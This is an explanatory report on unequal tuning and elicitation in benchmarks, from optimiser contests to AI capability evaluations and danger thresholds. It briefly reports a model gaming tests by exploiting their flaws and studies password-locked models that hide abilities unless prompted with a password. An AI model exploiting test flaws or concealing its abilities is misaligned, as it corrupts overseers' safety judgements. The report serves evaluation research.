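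Schedule-Free AdamW won again among the 13 self-tuning entries of 2026. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. The entrant set this feature to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the longest task lasted about 113,000, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. It scored 0.519, while an AdEMAMix entry that actually used the feature scored 0.246. As in the optimiser studies described earlier, a carefully tuned old method beat most of the new ones.

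Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 settings of each of four optimisers on all nine tasks. The scores below are the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target, averaged over the tasks, so higher is better. The team used projected times for runs that missed the target.

| Optimiser | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 |
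| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 |

NAdamW wins if the same setting must be used for every task, but Muon wins easily if users can tune for each task. With five or fewer trials, DiLoCo had the highest expected score because only one of its 100 settings did very badly, compared with at least 70 for each of the other methods. The organisers' choice of tuning budget therefore affects which method wins.

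### Four remedies for unequal effort

| Remedy | Question it answers | Main cost | Side it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every system an equal tuning budget | Which is better for someone with this budget? | Many test runs | The system that responds faster to tuning |
| Allow any tuning, but require disclosure | What has each side achieved so far? | Competitors' engineering time | The side with more engineers |
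| Let each system's advocates tune it | How do the systems compare in expert hands? | Finding willing experts for every system | The system with the more committed backers |
| Have a neutral party tune every system | What would a competent outsider get? | The tester's time | The system that works well with common tools |

Enforcing an equal tuning budget can take a lot of compute. Scoring the first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight GPUs each, which would have taken more than five years on a single machine.

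Allowing any tuning requires much less work from the organisers, since the competitors do most of it. Disclosure can also make tuning less unequal over time. Once a company publishes the compiler flags it used for a SPEC result, a rival with a similar chip and the same compiler can start from them without repeating the search.

Letting each side tune its own entry works badly when one side has no advocate. Intel and AMD will both tune their own processors for SPEC's tests, but the baseline in a research paper may be a 20-year-old algorithm or a free library whose developers have other priorities, as OpenFHE's may have had. Researchers using such a baseline could invite an outside expert to improve it before they publish.

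A neutral tester often has little time for tuning. A full run of SPEC's four 2026 suites takes about 30 hours on SPEC's example machine, not counting compilation. Chips and Cheese (2024), a site that analyses processors, ran the 2017 suites with the free compiler GCC. Its tester acknowledged that chip makers' own compilers might give better scores, but didn't want to spend time working out flags for each. In the single-compiler tests mentioned earlier, ServeTheHome measured only base performance and labelled the scores as unofficial estimates. Neutral results like these are most useful to someone who will use the same compiler.

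Organisers can combine the remedies. AlgoPerf's entrants are advocates for their own methods, for example, but they compete under an equal budget of trials.

### What to disclose about tuning

Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a training algorithm should also publish its default settings or search ranges and a tuning procedure, preferably one that adapts to the user's budget. This lets other people use the method properly. To judge whether a comparison was fair, readers also need to know how much work went into each side. Here is what a disclosure might look like for an imaginary accelerator that ran ten times as fast as a CPU:

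| Item | Accelerator | CPU baseline |
|---|---|---|
| People and hours | Three of the chip's designers, 900 hours | One of the same designers, 16 hours |
| Trials, including discarded ones | 400 versions | 6 versions |
| Compute used for tuning | 2,000 hours on one chip | 3 hours on one CPU |
| Prior libraries and tools | A new compiler written for the chip | A mature compiler and mathematics library |
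| Stopping rule | No gain above 1% in 100 hours | Stopped once the accelerator was ten times as fast |
| Was performance still rising? | Barely | Yes, by 25% in the last 4 hours |

The reported number of trials should include preliminary trials that narrowed the range of settings. The hours spent tuning are more informative if readers also know how experienced the people doing it were.

The difference in hours does not by itself make this comparison unfair, because 16 hours might have been enough with the CPU's mature library. The last two rows are more worrying because they show that the designers stopped tuning the CPU version when they had the result they wanted, while it was still improving quickly. The hardware's real advantage is therefore probably less than tenfold. If the CPU version had gone a week without improving at 80% of its roofline bound, the tenfold figure would be much more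 convincing, even with the same imbalance in hours.

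## What a reported capability evaluation can support

Developers use test scores to argue that a new model beats its rivals, or that it is not dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Researchers also plot scores from different years to measure progress. Unequal or insufficient elicitation affects each of these uses differently.

### Strong elicitation and controlled comparison

In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether a test supports a controlled comparison or a claim about what a model can do under strong elicitation. A strong-elicitation test should give the model the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. A controlled comparison can use one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen beforehand.

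One score can rarely support both claims. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness compressed earlier text to keep the important information. A shared harness without this feature would treat all models alike but understate what GPT-5.5 can do. A harness with the feature would better measure its ability, but the score would not be comparable with another model's score from a basic harness. ARC Prize's standard and adapter scores for GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, are another example of this conflict.

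Ideally, evaluators would build the best harness for each model and task, and one set of scores could then serve both purposes. OpenAI calls this impractical and advises evaluators who compare models in separately optimised set-ups to label the result a comparison of whole systems.

Even with strong elicitation, a score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that solves 45% of a set of tasks might solve more with a better set-up. This is clearest when the score is still rising with the budget. In hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off at the largest budget. Even a curve that has levelled off shows only the limit of one harness, and a better harness could raise the score further.

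The successes also have to be genuine. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 13 hours, meaning it would complete half of the tasks that take a human expert that long. Reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### OpenAI's recommendation of its own harness

OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own harness, because users are likely to work with it. It also suggests Codex CLI as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies.

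The first request suits a test for dangerous abilities. If Codex helps the model, it raises the measured danger, which works against OpenAI's interest in appearing safe. The second suggestion could benefit OpenAI commercially, because its models may work better in Codex than its rivals' models do. In the CORE-Bench experiment described earlier, GPT-5.4 did far better in Codex CLI than in CORE-Agent.

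A company's own harness is not always the best one for its models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these two harnesses with METR's default harness. Claude Code did not seem to give Anthropic's Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than the default did, and Codex did not seem to give GPT-5 a longer one either. These results cover only two models and one collection of tasks, which doesn't rule out an advantage for Codex elsewhere. A comparison that uses Codex should therefore include at least one harness from another source.

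### Correcting failures or leaving them in

METR's elicitation guidelines describe one way to do strong elicitation, which is meant to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work without requiring the evaluator to do all of it. The evaluator gives the model basic fine-tuning and good tools, improves the set-up on a development set of tasks, and then scores the model on a separate test set. The evaluator treats each failure according to its cause.

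| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Correct it even on the test set, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to correct it on the development set, then leave any that remain |
| Trade-off | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or correct it on the development set and leave any that remain |

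Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs, refuses in 12, fails in 8 because of crashes and makes real mistakes in 40. Its raw score is 40%, or 60% if the refusals and crashes count as successes. Preventing the refusals and crashes and repeating those 20 runs would probably give a figure in between. The 60% is a cautious estimate for judging danger, because someone who stole the model could train it not to refuse. A customer who can't retrain the model would get closer to 40%.

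METR limits the evaluator's discretion by requiring that excluded or repeated runs never lower the total score. It also warns that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct.

In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe Inspect Evals, a public collection of over 70 tests. They compare models using unelicited responses, without adapting prompts or harnesses to each model. They point out that nobody can try every elicitation technique on every model, and that leaving all of them out keeps the treatment consistent.

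Scores obtained without elicitation may fall short of what each model can do, and even a plain prompt may suit some models better than others. Such scores help show how models compare without special preparation, but they are weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

### Declaring a danger threshold uncrossed

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model scores 40%. Since *P* = *C* × *f*, the model's ceiling *C* is 40% divided by *f*, the fraction of that ceiling the testers attained. The ceiling is below 50% only if *f* is above 0.8. If the testers reached 70% of what a skilled attacker could get from the model, the ceiling is about 57%, and the model has crossed the threshold undetected.

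Weak elicitation always biases the result towards calling a dangerous model safe. If the model had scored 55% and its successes were genuine, better elicitation could only have confirmed that it was over the threshold. The developer therefore needs evidence that its elicitation was good mainly when it claims that a model is below the threshold.

A low success rate may also understate the risk. If a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $200, the expected cost per success is $4,000, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI recommends reporting this cost when a test allows repeated attempts.

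Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how a test could support an upper bound on what people can do with a model. The developer hires testers to stand in for likely attackers. If the testers have more skill and time than the attackers, and still can't get the model to do something dangerous, the attackers probably can't either. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and is probably more skilled.

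The same team could not represent everyone who might work on a model once anyone can download it for free. Better harnesses and training methods might make that model much more dangerous over the years. If the model instead stays secure on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve, and add safeguards or withdraw the model if necessary.

A developer can also act before a score reaches the threshold. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that any such safety margin is large enough to cover further elicitation. Results in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the margin may have to be wide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the paper's simple harness, which provided a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and allowed up to 50 messages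 and 2 million tokens per task. It scored 62.2%, 1.9 times as high, with the best public harness known to use the model. To allow for a difference of this size, a developer with a 50% threshold would have to act at a measured score of about 27%.

A margin this wide would impose extra safeguards on many models that don't need them. It may also be wider than a careful evaluator needs, because Pimpale and colleagues deliberately kept their harness simple. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and they note that the best harnesses often use more computing at test time and include benchmark-specific advice that might not help on other tasks.

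### Comparing a tuned model with a rival's default set-up

The same two figures show how much a developer could gain from unequal elicitation in an advertisement. If its own model and a rival's were both Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it tested its own in the better harness and the rival's in the simple one, it would report a 29-point lead due entirely to the harness.

The bias favours the model that received more elicitation, by the ratio formula given earlier. As with unequal tuning budgets, that model's win may come from the extra effort, but if it loses anyway, readers can be fairly confident that the other model has the higher ceiling.

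A developer can copy the score a rival published instead of testing the rival's model. The rival presumably elicited its own model well, so this avoids the risk that the developer elicits it poorly. But the two scores may come from different harnesses, token budgets and scoring rules, and the rival may have had more time or money for elicitation. Readers can use such a comparison to judge the two finished products, but it remains uncertain which underlying model is better. Running both models in each company's harness, with matching budgets, would help separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

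### Trends over time

A trend compares models from different years, so it depends on whether elicitation was equally good for all of them. If an old model has ceiling *C*₁ and attained fraction *f*₁, and a new one has *C*₂ and *f*₂, the measured number of doublings between them is

log₂(*C*₂/*C*₁) + log₂(*f*₂/*f*₁)

The first term is real progress and the second is the change in elicitation. Suppose the best possible time horizon rises from 60 to 240 minutes in a year, doubling every six months.

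| Elicitation | Old model, minutes | New model, minutes | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models reach their ceilings | 60 | 240 | 6 months |
| The old model reaches half its ceiling | 30 | 240 | 4 months |
| The new model reaches half its ceiling | 60 | 120 | 12 months |
| Both reach half their ceilings | 30 | 120 | 6 months |

Progress looks faster than it was when new models get more elicitation effort, and slower when old models do. Equally poor elicitation makes both scores too low but leaves the rate of progress correct. Unequal effort distorts the rate less over a longer period. An error of a factor of two adds or removes one doubling, which is half of the real progress in this example but only a tenth of the progress over five years at the same rate.

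METR's time horizons are a well-known series of this kind. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that for each new model, METR staff choose a harness, adjust it on a development set to remove spurious failures, and then run the main test. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, but METR does not report how long it spends on the harness. OpenAI considers the series a good example of a standardised evaluation because METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for all the results it reports together.

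Starace writes that METR spent two to three weeks tuning harnesses for two of its models and less on the others. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says that METR tested most models in one standard harness and modified it slightly for o1 and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from late 2024. These may be the same two models, but a slight modification might not have taken weeks, so it is unclear how much the effort differed.

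If those two models did get better elicitation than the rest, the direction of the bias depends on the period the trend covers. They were among the newest models in METR's first published trend, in March 2025, so high scores for them would have made that trend too steep. They would be among the oldest in a trend that starts in late 2024, and the same high scores would make that trend too flat.

Retesting old models in the new set-up can reduce such differences, but it isn't always possible. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR moved to new testing software and a larger set of tasks, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series. It left out some of the others because they were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the harness. A harness designed for current models can therefore put old ones at a disadvantage, even if every model runs in it.

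Most of the new estimates were within the old ones' margins of error, but estimates for older models tended to fall, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The new tasks and software may explain both shifts without any difference in elicitation, but they show how sensitive the measured doubling time is to small changes in older models' scores.

Pimpale and colleagues found a much larger effect on forecasts. They predicted SWE-bench Verified scores once from their own tests of 17 models in the simple harness and once from those results combined with the best scores on public leaderboards.

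| Forecast | Score in January 2026 | Date of reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation | 54% | January 2028 |
| High elicitation | 87% | March 2026 |

The low-elicitation forecast treats all models alike but describes what they can do in a basic harness. The high-elicitation forecast is closer to what people had actually achieved, but nearly every score in it comes from a different harness, so it mixes progress in models with progress in harnesses. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because far fewer people had worked on harnesses for Cybench. If so, the gap is small more because the benchmark had received little elicitation than because little improvement was possible.

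### Academic papers that test older models

Published research can understate what current AI can do because it tests old or cheap models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models on practical tasks, such as medical or legal questions.

They measured how far behind each paper was using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The gap is the ECI of the best publicly available model when the researchers ran their test, minus the ECI of the best model in the paper. If the best model in a paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet (ECI 142.0) and the best available at the time of the test was Claude Opus 4.5 (ECI 149.9), the gap would be 7.9.

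The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The best models gained about 12.5 points per year in this period, so the median paper was roughly ten months behind. The gap grew by about 4 points per year.

Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could check gave the date of the test. For the rest, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. The size of the gap depends heavily on this assumption.

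| Date of the test | Median gap, ECI points |
|---|---|
| Only papers that state the date (746 papers) | 3.52 |
| If not stated, 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| If not stated, 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| If not stated, the day of publication | 14.84 |

The median is positive in every row, which is strong evidence that papers lag behind the best models, but the size of the lag is uncertain by a factor of about four. The papers that state a date also may not be typical. In medicine, 28% of papers state one, compared with 5% in coding.

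Gringras and Salahshoor call the overall problem the publication elicitation gap, but the ECI figures measure only the age and quality of the models that researchers chose, not how well they elicited them. The evidence on elicitation comes from what the papers disclose. Among papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated in the full text whether it was on, and 2.2% did so in the abstract. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to them. Even good disclosure doesn't guarantee good elicitation, since a paper can describe a poor prompt in detail.

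An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A reader of such an abstract could easily take a result from an old model without tools as a statement about current AI. The 52.5% estimate depends somewhat on judgement. Two people checked the classification, and relying on only one of them would change the estimate to 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the person.

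The audit found no good evidence that papers reporting failures of AI tested weaker models than papers reporting successes. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in the papers reporting failures, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments, so they can't say which conclusions would change with a newer model or better elicitation.

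The audit has other weaknesses. A language model classified the papers, and the researchers checked its classifications against human ones for only 231 of them. They could retrieve the full text of about a quarter of the papers. They estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant articles in two large subject areas, though the ones it missed don't seem to have tested newer models.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how omissions can accumulate. They start from a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, such as an older model, no reasoning and no tools, to reach 9.9%. Only three of the downgrades rest on direct measurements, and each of those also changes the model, so the 9.9% is a rough guess. The 80.8% is more useful as a check on the forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026. It is much closer to their high-elicitation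 forecast of 87% than to their low-elicitation forecast of 54%. The lower forecast may still have been right about simple harnesses, but it would have been a poor guide to what AI could do.

### Testing elicitation on hidden abilities

Evaluators seldom know the most a model can do, so they can't easily tell whether they have done enough elicitation. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model with a known ability that it normally hides. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Testers then try to recover those abilities without the password.

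Suppose a locked model scores 20% on a set of problems without the password and 80% with it. If elicitation without the password raises the score to 65%, it has recovered 45 of the 60 hidden points, or 75% of the hidden ability.

In these experiments, fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered the ability, even when the examples came from a narrower field than the test. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, can be used without such examples if testers can judge the model's answers. It also often recovered the ability, but less reliably.

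*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the hidden ability harder to recover. Besides ordinary password-locked models, it used a new kind trained with a method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity that would lead to an unwanted answer. The researchers compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering (changing the model's internal activity directly while it runs) as ways to recover the ability.

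On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered it in the new kind. Combining methods seemed to help, and the study recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

If an elicitation method fails to recover an ability from a password-locked model, the evaluator has good reason to distrust the method, because the ability was certainly there. Passing is weaker evidence that the method works. Prompting, for example, would have passed on the multiple-choice questions but missed the ability to write code in a model of the same kind. A password-locked model also already has the full ability, whereas a real model may fail because it lacks a suitable tool or loses track of a long task. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* cautions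 that natural elicitation failures may differ from artificial ones.

Fine-tuning also has a weakness on tasks where models work differently from people. Redwood Research gives the example of a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training a model to imitate human solutions might make it worse at such tasks, and evaluators could mistake the weaker performance for the limit of its ability.

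METR's guidelines mention password-locked models as one possible check. Evaluators should also apply their whole procedure to a well-known model, such as GPT-4, and see whether the score is about what they expect. Ideally, a second team then tries to improve substantially on the first team's result. If it succeeds, the first team's elicitation was insufficient. Otherwise, the result is more convincing, especially if the second team took a different approach and had plenty of time.

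### What evaluators should disclose

OpenAI recommends that standards for outside evaluations require a report to state its claim, describe the tasks, and specify the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. The report should also give the limits on tokens, attempts, time and cost, explain the elicitation methods, and describe the checks for cheating, refusals and faulty tasks. These recommendations are for national and international standards that are still being developed, and they allow exceptions for security and confidentiality.

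This list would let readers see most of the differences between two set-ups, but it doesn't specifically include the hours people spent improving each one. A report could therefore follow the list closely and still omit that the evaluators spent three weeks on one model's harness and an afternoon on another's.

METR's guidelines call for less detail about the budget and more about the remaining failures. Evaluators should read every test run that scored below the maximum, describe why the model failed, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically. Another team can test this declaration, which makes it more useful than a general assurance that elicitation was thorough.

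For academic papers, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact model version, the kind of ability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences in most papers. Such details also help others repeat a test. When Abbas and colleagues add a test to Inspect Evals, they aim to reproduce published results to within 5%. They often have to investigate larger differences because the original researchers did not publish their exact settings.
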